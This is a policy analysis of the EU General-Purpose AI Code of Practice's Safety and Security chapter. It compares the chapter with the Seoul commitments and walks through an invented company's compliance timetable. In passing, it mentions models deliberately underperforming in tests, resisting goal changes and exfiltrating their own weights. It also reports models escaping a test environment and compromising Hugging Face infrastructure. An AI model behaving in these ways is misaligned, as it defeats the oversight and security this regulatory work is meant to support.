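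The final chapter keeps the same four compulsory risks but gives companies less room to ignore the second list. Companies must compile a list of possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, and then identify which of these risks their model poses. The chairs added public mental health and concentration of power to the examples. A company can still conclude that only the four compulsory risks apply, but it must tell the AI Office how it looked for others.

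### Outside evaluators

From the start, the experts wanted outsiders to test the most capable models, as The Decoder's headline *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* indicates. By the second draft, the chairs had allowed an exception for models sufficiently similar to existing ones.

Stakeholders objected that there were too few qualified evaluators and that some might not protect trade secrets. Some stakeholders were also concerned that the second draft had named the AI Office as a possible evaluator. In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs responded by delaying the requirement until 2 November 2025, letting companies refuse evaluators who would not protect confidential information, and making clear that companies could choose their own evaluators. A company that searched and found nobody suitable could still release its model, but it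 had to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

The final chapter drops the delay and keeps the exception for a failed search. Its example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days, whereas the third draft specified at least two weeks. But the final chapter narrows the evaluators' task. The third draft required them to assess the systemic risks themselves, including by testing the model. Now they only have to test the model, and the company decides what the results mean for the risk.

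### Publishing frameworks and reports

The second draft required companies to publish their frameworks and their reports on each model, with redactions. The third required this only where publication was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The chairs said this fitted the AI Act better, though they noted that publishing such documents was already common in the industry. The final chapter has a similar condition and requires only summaries.

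The chairs' explanation suggests that the obstacle was legal. Article 55 does not mention publication, so the chairs could justify a duty to publish only as a means of reducing risk. As a result, publishing a framework, the only Seoul promise with a deadline, became conditional in the code. However, companies must give the AI Office their full frameworks, which they never promised to do in Seoul.

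### Who asked for what

The chairs explained most of their changes in notes attached to the third draft. They usually attributed requests to "stakeholders", so it is often unclear whether a company, a campaign group or a government asked for a change.

Providers in particular had complained that regular reviews of their frameworks, and of whether they were following them, would create work without making models much safer. They wanted reviews only when something important had changed. The chairs removed the separate review of whether a company was following its framework and replaced a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models with more flexible triggers.

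Both ideas returned in the final chapter. Companies must record any time they did not follow their framework and explain why. They must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The chairs did not explain these reversals in their closing statement.

Civil society groups and smaller companies supported a reference to the EU whistleblower directive. Others feared that restating a law in different words would create confusion, so the chairs moved the reference from the commitment to an explanatory passage. Several respondents wanted companies to keep records of serious incidents for longer than the twelve months in the second draft. The chairs extended the period to three years, and then to five in the final text.

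The chairs recorded meeting representatives from the European Parliament and the national governments, but not what either group had asked for. Prović describes pressure from the US administration mainly as a threat to enforcement, which would need political will in Brussels. Companies had also threatened to delay releasing their models in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had reportedly said that the EU would not bargain over its digital rules in trade talks. Prović does not connect any of this to a particular clause of the code.

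### How the chairs defended the result

The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the European Commission's final chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in an accompanying statement. They still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

In their notes on the drafts, the chairs said they wanted each measure to have a basis in the AI Act and to be proportionate, meaning effective, necessary and not too burdensome. They also wanted companies to focus their effort on the largest risks. For example, they allowed a company to reuse earlier risk analysis for a new version of a safe model. But they warned that a loose definition of "similar" models would create a large loophole, and asked for critical comments on which models should count as similar.

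Most of the closing statement is about what the Commission still had to do. The chairs had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the AI Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it, add other criteria or make exemptions quicker to obtain. Prović estimated that about 33 models already exceeded the threshold in July 2025. One provider can have several models, which may explain part of the gap between 33 models and 5 to 15 providers, but the estimate still supports the chairs' concern.

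They also asked for:

- a review of the code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases
- a dedicated AI Office channel for whistleblowers
- 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act
- a unit to follow technical developments at the frontier

The chairs asked for a whistleblower channel just after weakening the code's own protection. They evidently saw a real gap but thought the Commission was better placed to fill it. In asking for staff, they were also warning that companies' reports would be of little use if nobody had the time and skill to read them.

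### The evidence that Seoul shaped the code

The most direct evidence of Seoul's influence is a note in the European Commission's third draft. The draft required companies to state in their frameworks whether and when outsiders, including governments, would have a say in decisions about a model. In the note, the chairs explained that companies did not have to seek such input, only to be open about whether they did, and cited the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Outcome 3.VIII)" as a precedent. In paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, companies likewise promise to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". The final chapter keeps the requirement but drops the reference to Seoul.

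The third draft also repeated a phrase from paragraph VII of the Seoul text. It let companies redact sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The chairs later removed the phrase. The final chapter lets companies withhold such information without weighing its protection against the benefit to the public, so the code is less demanding than the pledge on this point.

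The AI Act's instruction to consider "international approaches" is weaker evidence of Seoul's influence. It allowed the chairs to draw on the Seoul commitments but did not require them to. From the first draft onwards, the chairs made alignment with such approaches a drafting principle, but the examples they gave were standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standards bodies, not company pledges.

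Some of the code's drafters were also close to the earlier debates. Bengio said in May 2024 that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the Seoul commitments, and he later helped to write the EU code. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair for governance, co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. The chairs therefore very likely knew the Seoul text well, but this is not strong evidence that they copied it.

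The framework format is the most visible similarity between the code and the Seoul commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* notes that the framework in the code's second draft and the one promised in Seoul both contained essentially the core elements of companies' existing policies. The second draft also proposed if-then requirements to match safeguards to risks. The chairs went beyond the existing policies in some respects, for instance by asking companies to describe the path by which a model could cause harm and to estimate when it might reach each level of risk. Both requests resemble what critics had said company frameworks lacked.

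But the format is older than the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government had all set it out in 2023, and the chairs could have taken it from any of them. Prović presents the code as giving legal weight to an international consensus that also included the British guidance, an American risk management framework and the G7's Hiroshima Process for advanced AI. The drafts largely support this account, although Prović works at the AI Office, which had an interest in showing that its rules were not a European invention.

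The code's list of risks cannot have come from the Seoul commitments, which do not name any. The AI Act's recitals already mentioned weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. The separate statement that ministers agreed in Seoul covered weapons and models that escape human oversight, so it may have reinforced the choice of risks.

Without Seoul, the code would still have covered testing, risk assessment, incident reporting and security, because Article 55 required them. The chairs could also have drawn on company frameworks for risk levels and rules on when to stop, but there would probably have been fewer of them, because the Seoul deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish. That made it easier for the chairs to treat such frameworks as normal industry practice. Apart from the clause on outside input, this indirect influence is probably Seoul's main contribution to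 the code.

### Did companies write their own rules?

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the third draft matched existing practice. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to the measures under the draft's sixteen safety commitments. For most measures, they found such passages from at least five companies.

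The study does not test compliance. A passage can be relevant to a measure and still commit a company to much less than the measure requires, and a company may not do what it has written. Five companies are fewer than half of those in the study, so a measure could have a precedent without being common practice.

SaferAI's scores suggest that there were few precedents for finding dangers not already on a company's list, for internal audit, or for letting outside evaluators publish freely. The third draft covered all three, so here the chairs were asking for more than most companies had put in writing.

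The precedents still support the charge that companies in effect wrote their own rules. The framework format came from them, and they had their own workshops with the chairs. The final chapter defines "best practice" as what providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks.

Companies also gained some freedom during drafting. In the second draft, they were asked to define their risk levels, where possible, on a scale that outsiders could compare across companies, but this request was dropped in the third. The European Commission's third draft required security equivalent to at least level 3 on RAND's scale. In the final chapter, each company sets its own security goal, but that goal must cover certain attackers, such as a team of about ten professional hackers with a budget of up to €1 million.

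Companies did not get everything they wanted. The final text restored the reviews that providers had called paperwork. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but three months later manipulation was still one of the four compulsory risks. Companies must also give outside evaluators free access to their models and may not retaliate when they publish findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. The chapter often expects companies to match the state of the art, which it defines as going further than "best practice".

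Borrowing measures from companies also had a practical advantage, since a provider can hardly call a measure unworkable if it or a competitor already uses it. Criticism of this borrowing is most convincing on risk thresholds. The chairs decided which four risks every company must assess, but each company still decides how much of each risk is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments.

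## What the code's Safety and Security chapter requires

The final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains ten commitments, a glossary and four appendices in 40 pages. Under the first four commitments, a provider writes down its rules for managing systemic risks, looks for the risks its model poses, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards under Commitments 5 and 6 and repeats the assessment. The last four cover reports to the AI Office, responsibilities inside the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

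When the code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is clearest about procedure, setting firm deadlines for most documents but letting each provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

### One model's timetable

Tamarisk, an invented company, has signed the code and sells its models in the EU. In January 2027 it plans a new model, Heron, and calculates that the training will exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

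| Date | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Tamarisk learns that Heron will pass the computing threshold | Starts the AI Act's two-week notification period |
| 18 January | Tamarisk notifies the Commission | Last day of that period |
| 15 February | Tamarisk's management approves its safety framework | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 February | The AI Office gets the full framework | Within five business days of approval |
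| 22 February to 19 March | Tamarisk advertises for outside evaluators | The chapter's example of a proper search is 20 business days |
| 5 to 30 April | Evaluators and Tamarisk's own staff test Heron | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests |
| 1 June | Heron goes on sale, and the AI Office gets the Model Report | By release |
| 22 June | Last day for the full Model Report if Tamarisk sent an interim one on 1 June | Up to 15 business days' delay |
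| 8 September | Tamarisk learns that criminals used Heron to break into a retailer's network | Starts the incident deadlines |
| 13 September | Initial incident report | Within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 11 October | Intermediate report, as the incident is still unresolved | At least every four weeks |
| 1 December | Updated Model Report | At least every six months |
| 14 December | Final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident, here on 15 October |
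| 1 June 2028 | Review of the framework | At least every 12 months from release |

Tamarisk has to meet the earlier of the two deadlines for its framework. If it had planned to release Heron on 8 February, it would have needed an approved framework by 25 January. With a June release, the four-week limit comes first, so Tamarisk has to settle its rules well before it knows how dangerous the finished model will be.

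### The framework (Commitment 1)

The framework describes how Tamarisk assesses and reduces systemic risks. METR (2025) interprets this as requiring a company to explain how it will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. The duty may be wider, because the glossary's definition of risk mitigation also includes governance measures, such as reporting and assigning responsibilities.

The framework must also include:

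- the points at which the company will run extra, lighter tests, and why it chose them
- its criteria for accepting a risk, and the safeguards it would need at each systemic risk tier
- forecasts of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead, and how
- who is responsible for managing the risks
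- how it will update the framework

The forecasts can be rough. Tamarisk might write that it expects to have a model by some time between late 2027 and mid-2029 that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, as long as it states its assumptions and explains how uncertain it is. The forecast would give the AI Office some warning.

The lighter tests let a company monitor a model during development. For example, Tamarisk might run automated tests each time the computing power used in Heron's training doubles. If a result looks worrying, Tamarisk widens the assessment or carries out the full process early. Whatever the results, it must complete the full process before release, and again if something materially undermines its reasons for thinking the model is safe.

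In the yearly review, Tamarisk checks whether its rules still suit the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. It also records any breaches of those rules and the reasons for them, and plans how to prevent more. It must hold the review sooner if it has good reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. Each new version needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. A changelog with gaps like those in OpenAI's April 2025 update would not meet this requirement.

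### Identifying the risks (Commitment 2)

The chapter defines the four risks that every provider must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
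- harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Tamarisk must then look for other systemic risks. To help, an appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model or its surroundings as possible sources of risk. For example, a model's being able to tell when it is being tested is a capability, resisting changes to its goals is a tendency, and having access to a power station's controls would be a feature of its surroundings.

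Suppose Heron favours men when it ranks job applicants. If much weaker models do the same, Tamarisk could argue that the bias falls outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, however much harm it does, because it is not specific to advanced capabilities.

For each risk it identifies, Tamarisk writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In a biological weapons scenario, a small group with no scientific training might get past Heron's filters and use its advice to grow a virus.

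### Analysing the risks (Commitment 3)

Tamarisk begins its analysis with information that does not depend on Heron, such as published research, past incidents and interviews with experts, and uses it to design tests. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers have a chance of finding unexpected abilities.

Suppose Tamarisk recruits 60 people with no laboratory training and gives them harmless stand-in tasks for the five stages of making a virus. On average, they complete one stage with only a search engine and three with Heron's help.

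That result means little unless the testers drew out the model's full capabilities. They must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could get from it, perhaps by giving Heron extra tools or fine-tuning it. They must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Depending on the risk, they may need to test a version with as few safeguards as possible. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results, and the results should reflect how the model behaves outside the test.

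Next, Tamarisk maps the steps by which Heron could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds, so the new duty to estimate the risk itself goes further than usual practice. The chapter doesn't require numbers, though. It accepts ratings such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact, and two companies could easily use the same words for very different dangers.

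The tests are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a technical report from October 2026, found that evaluations of biological risk differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also found that companies concentrated on standard public release and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give approved users capabilities that the public does not get. GovAI recommended a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks.

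The chapter often requires "state-of-the-art" methods, but these may still be poor. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study published by the Commission's research centre, describes the available safety benchmarks as still in development. It proposes using them alongside capability tests, which give an incomplete picture of the harm a model might cause.

### When outsiders must test the model

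Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. The company is exempt from using outside evaluators if the model is similar to a safe existing model, or if the company started looking for evaluators early, promptly contacted those it found and still could not appoint anyone qualified.

Suppose Tamarisk finds evaluators for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It can rely on its own manipulation tests if it allows for the extra uncertainty, and it has to justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report.

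Evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. They must not be controlled by the provider or depend on it financially, which would presumably rule out a testing firm that gets most of its income from that provider. The provider must give them suitable access, time and computing power. It may not store or analyse their test questions or Heron's answers without permission, which makes it harder for Tamarisk to train a later model to pass the same test.

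Measure 3.5 has a similar number but covers research after release. Tamarisk must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to Heron's most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning the model produces. It publishes its criteria for choosing the evaluators. If they find a problem, Tamarisk can delay publication of the finding by no more than 30 business days unless, for example, earlier publication would materially increase the risk.

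### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4)

The provider sets its own criteria for accepting a risk. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable systemic risk tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the provider can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

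Tamarisk might define three tiers for biological weapons:

| Tier | What the model can do | What Tamarisk must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help novices complete at least two of the five stages | Filter dangerous requests |
| 2 | Help novices complete at least four stages | Also restrict advanced biology to approved laboratories and strengthen security |
| 3 | Help experts design a new pathogen | Not release the model |

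Novices using Heron completed three stages, and that result alone would put the model in tier 1. But Tamarisk must add a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after the tests and safeguards that attackers might bypass. It decides that a determined group could manage one more stage, so it treats Heron as a tier 2 model. The chapter requires an appropriate margin but doesn't specify its size, so a less cautious company could have kept Heron in tier 1 on the same result.

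Tamarisk could also have started tier 2 at five stages. The chapter doesn't set the number, but the company has to justify how its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

AI Frontiers describes the tiers as a form of pre-commitment, because a company decides in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable instead of using its discretion around the time of release. But Tamarisk can still change its tiers between February and June if it records and explains the change. GovAI recommends that companies link each capability threshold to a named response, whereas the chapter requires only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier.

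In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the broader criticism that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms, including "safe", providers still partly define for themselves. Companies also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

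The chapter already addresses some of this criticism. A company must explain in its Model Report how it decided to go ahead and what safety margin it used, and it must keep track of its key decisions. But these explanations go to the AI Office, so the public may never see them, and each company writes them in its own terms, so officials may struggle to compare them.

Under Measure 4.2, Tamarisk can proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so Tamarisk could not comply just by limiting an unacceptable model to its own staff. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, Tamarisk must deal with them before proceeding. It may have to restrict Heron, hold it back or withdraw it from sale. It then adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

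Measure 4.2 makes no express exception for companies with careless rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI had both written clauses that let them lower their safeguards in such cases. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed these "marginal-risk" clauses at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories set up this taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the code consistently. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary by the digital policy project CADE, reports that the AI Office said companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The AI Office therefore apparently tolerates them.

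### Safeguards and security (Commitments 5 and 6)

Because Tamarisk treats Heron as a tier 2 model, it filters requests about pathogens and offers the advanced biology features only to laboratories it has checked. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filters and staged access, but Tamarisk can choose others. Its safeguards must be robust enough against people who try to get round them, and Tamarisk has to test this.

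The right safeguards depend on how the company releases its model. A filter on Tamarisk's servers can protect a model that customers use over the internet. If Tamarisk published Heron's weights, that filter would be useless, and it would need safeguards that survive attempts to retrain the model.

Commitment 6 covers theft and leaks. Tamarisk must set a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers it intends to stop, which must include professional criminal hackers, insiders, and any others it expects given what its models can do. The text does not mention foreign intelligence services, so a company has to judge when its models are valuable enough to attract them. "Insiders" includes AI models, because a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

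An appendix lists specific measures for meeting the goal. Tamarisk must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, run background checks on people who could gain access to them and review access rights at least every six months. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The duty ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

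### The Model Report (Commitment 7)

Tamarisk uses the Model Report to make its case that Heron is safe enough to sell. It has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold. For instance, it might write that its case depends on attackers being unable to remove Heron's refusals easily. If someone published an easy way to remove them, Tamarisk would have to update the report.

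The report also describes how Tamarisk built Heron, how the model should behave and which instructions it should refuse. It includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. AI Office staff can use these samples to check whether Heron failed a biology test because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer. Tamarisk must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

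The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The chapter has no approval step, so Tamarisk can deliver the report and start selling Heron on the same day. If the AI Office considers Tamarisk to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, so Heron could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results. Tamarisk must then provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risks.

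A company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. If Tamarisk wants to let Heron operate laboratory equipment from August, it may first have to redo the full assessment and update the report, because new tools can materially change what a model can do. Tamarisk can skip the December update if Heron's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

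### Responsibilities inside the company (Commitment 8)

Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The chapter presumes that a company meets the measure if it assigns them roughly as follows:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
| Managing the risks themselves | The executives in charge of research and products, and managers under them |
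| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Checking for the board that the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The separation puts some distance between the people who check a risky decision and those who gain from it. If Tamarisk's head of research were also its chief risk officer, the same person would push to release Heron and judge whether it was safe. Tamarisk could use a different structure, but it would lose the presumption and have to show that its arrangement works. An internal audit department is not strictly compulsory, since the general rule mentions one only "if available".

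The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and states that companies must describe how they have allocated the four responsibilities in their frameworks.

The report interprets the voluntary code using the usual legal methods, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the idea that a rule should have practical effect). Under this approach, Tamarisk could hardly comply by appointing a chief risk officer with no staff and no access to test results. Measure 8.2 supports this conclusion because it requires suitable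 staff, money, information and computing power for everyone who holds one of these responsibilities.

The European Commission's report also compares Commitment 8 with best practice in other safety-critical industries and lists priorities based on its analysis, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. These make it easier for an official to question a company about the commitment. Measure 8.3, on a healthy risk culture, is harder to check.

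Some companies already had parts of this structure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared their arrangements with Measure 8.1. At Anthropic, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, reviewed decisions about risks and releases. OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee. But the institute found that some companies' frameworks mentioned neither internal nor external audits. Audits matter because a board committee can do little if its only information comes from the executives it oversees.

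### Serious incidents (Commitment 9)

The time a provider has to report an incident depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

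A company has five times as long to report a death as a disrupted power grid, so the deadlines are not ordered by how serious the harm is. This is probably because authorities can still limit the damage from a failing grid or an ongoing cyberattack if they hear about it quickly.

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Tamarisk's five days therefore run from 8 September, even if the retailer discovered the break-in weeks earlier. If the same attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted an electricity network, the first report would have been due on 10 September. The chapter allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

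In the initial report, Tamarisk states what happened, who was harmed, how Heron was involved, and what Tamarisk has done or plans to do in response. A root cause analysis can follow later. Tamarisk has to collect relevant information for this analysis before anything goes wrong, because logs and other evidence may otherwise disappear. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

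In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office and the public. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

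Near misses are one gap in the chapter. If Tamarisk stopped an attack like this just in time, no reporting deadline would apply, because a near miss is by definition not a serious incident. The AI Office might still learn of it through an updated Model Report, but only if the near miss materially undermined Tamarisk's case that Heron was safe.

### Records and publication (Commitment 10)

Tamarisk must keep detailed descriptions of Heron's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, in this case until June 2037. It must also be able to show how it made its main decisions about risk and why it chose particular methods. The AI Office receives this material only on request. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office began asking providers for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for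 providers of models that pose systemic risk.

The code requires companies to disclose much less to the public. AI Frontiers writes that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but it omits that this applies only when publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Tamarisk might conclude that independent biologists need to know how it tested Heron and publish a summary, or it might decide that telling the AI Office is enough. Any summary it publishes can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards.

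### Lighter rules for some models and companies

The broadest relief is for "similarly safe or safer" models. Suppose Tamarisk releases Heron Mini, a smaller and cheaper version, in October 2027. It can use Heron as a "safe reference model" if Heron has been through the full assessment, the AI Office has its Model Report and there is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Heron Mini must then meet three conditions:

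- Tamarisk does not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm
- it scores no higher than Heron on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk
- Tamarisk knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk

Tamarisk makes the comparison separately for each risk. Heron Mini might qualify for biological weapons but not for manipulation, perhaps because it is much better at imitating voices. Where the model qualifies, Tamarisk does not have to use outside evaluators before release or give researchers free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk Tamarisk has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. But Tamarisk must still produce a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

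A model that was on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if it never went through the full assessment. The company must have enough information about the model and no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This saves a lot of work on older models, but some later comparisons will use a model that nobody assessed under the chapter.

A model can lose its status as a reference model. If the September break-in gave Tamarisk reason to think that Heron's cyber risks were unacceptable, Tamarisk could no longer rely on the comparison with Heron for Heron Mini's cyber risks. It would have six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

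The chapter also eases some requirements for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", which are just above them in size. These firms can give less detail in their Model Reports if they lack the capacity. One board member can oversee risk instead of a committee, and if there is no internal audit department, the board itself can periodically review the system. The firms can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. They must still define risk tiers and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, because a dangerous model from a small company can do as much harm as one from a large company.

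The third exemption covers only security. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. If another developer released the weights of a model more capable than Heron in 2028, the code would no longer require Tamarisk to protect Heron's weights, but Tamarisk's other duties would continue. A single powerful open model could therefore remove the security duty from many weaker ones.

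## The Seoul commitments and the EU chapter compared clause by clause

The Safety and Security chapter is many times longer than the Seoul commitments, so almost every Seoul promise has a longer, and usually stricter, counterpart in the code. Seoul paragraphs II and VII appear more than once in the table because the code tightened some parts of them and loosened others.

| Seoul paragraph | Nearest EU provision | Verdict | Main reason |
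|---|---|---|---|
| I: assess risks before release | Measure 1.2, Commitments 2 and 3, Appendix 3.5 | Stricter | Fixed steps, with outside testers by default |
| II: set thresholds | Measure 4.1 | Stricter | Tiers must be measurable and reflect capabilities |
| II: get input on thresholds from governments and others | Measure 1.1 | Looser | Company only describes whether outsiders have a say |
| II and IV: decide what is too dangerous | Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | Equal | Company sets the limit and judges its own model |
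| III: plan safeguards | Measures 5.1, 6.1 and 6.2 | Stricter | Company must also apply them and test them against attack |
| IV: hold back a model that is too dangerous | Measure 4.2 | Stricter | Names internal use and models already on sale |
| V: invest in better methods | Measures 1.3 and 8.2 | Equal | Company must keep up with the state of the art but need not advance it |
| VI: assign roles and follow the rules | Measures 1.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | Stricter | Separate roles and a yearly review of breaches |
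| VII: inform the public | Measure 10.2 | Looser | Summaries, and only where necessary |
| VII: inform governments | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 | Stricter | AI Office gets the full documents |
| VIII: explain the role of outsiders | Measures 1.1, 7.2 and 7.4 | Equal | Similar content, addressed to the AI Office |

The verdicts compare what a company has to do if it keeps its word. They leave aside the legal force of each text.

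Some of the extra strictness comes from the wording. The Seoul text introduces most of its detail with "should", whereas the EU chapter uses "will" in almost every measure. Both texts also rely heavily on "appropriate". The Seoul text does not define the word, so a company can skip a step by deciding that it would not be appropriate. The EU chapter's glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company that skips a step has to argue that the step would not have served that purpose. Signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of that purpose and in line with AI Office guidance, so a company's own interpretation is not final.

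### Thresholds, assessments and documents for officials

Paragraph II lets a company choose what its thresholds measure. The code's tiers for the four specified risks must be measurable and depend at least partly on what the model can do. xAI's limit for biological weapons fits paragraph II, but it probably could not serve as a tier on its own, because it measures refusals rather than capabilities. The code also requires a tier that the model has not reached, so a company can't run out of limits as its models improve.

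The word "measurable" adds less than it seems to, because companies had already accepted in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and Measure 4.1 sets no standard of precision. OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help to novices might satisfy both texts.

The change to risk assessments is larger. Under paragraphs I and IV, each company could design its own assessment and its own process for handling a model that reached a threshold. Running one set of benchmarks in the week before launch might have satisfied paragraph I. The code prescribes the steps of a full assessment, which a company must finish before the model goes on sale and repeat if its case for the model's safety weakens.

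Officials also get more information under the code. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments let a company choose which "trusted actors" received confidential details, and when. A code signatory has to give the AI Office its full framework and its Model Reports by fixed deadlines. It can redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it. This exception covers any national security law that binds the company, so the American government could in principle limit what the AI Office learns about an American model.

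The code entitles the AI Office to documents but not to the model itself. Officials in Brussels had to negotiate before the EU's cybersecurity agency could test Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with a restricted release, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The power to inspect models comes from the AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

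### Duties with no Seoul counterpart

The Seoul commitments contain no procedure for reporting harm after a model's release. A company whose model had helped criminals shut down a hospital could have kept all eight commitments without telling anyone. Under Commitment 9 of the EU chapter, it would have to send the AI Office a first report within days.

In paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, which requires a model to test. The code adds forecasts of when a company will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far, so officials can prepare for models that do not exist yet.

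Third, the code gives independent evaluators free access to models after release and some protection from retaliation when they publish their findings. It gives weaker protection to employees who report risks. The Seoul text protects neither group.

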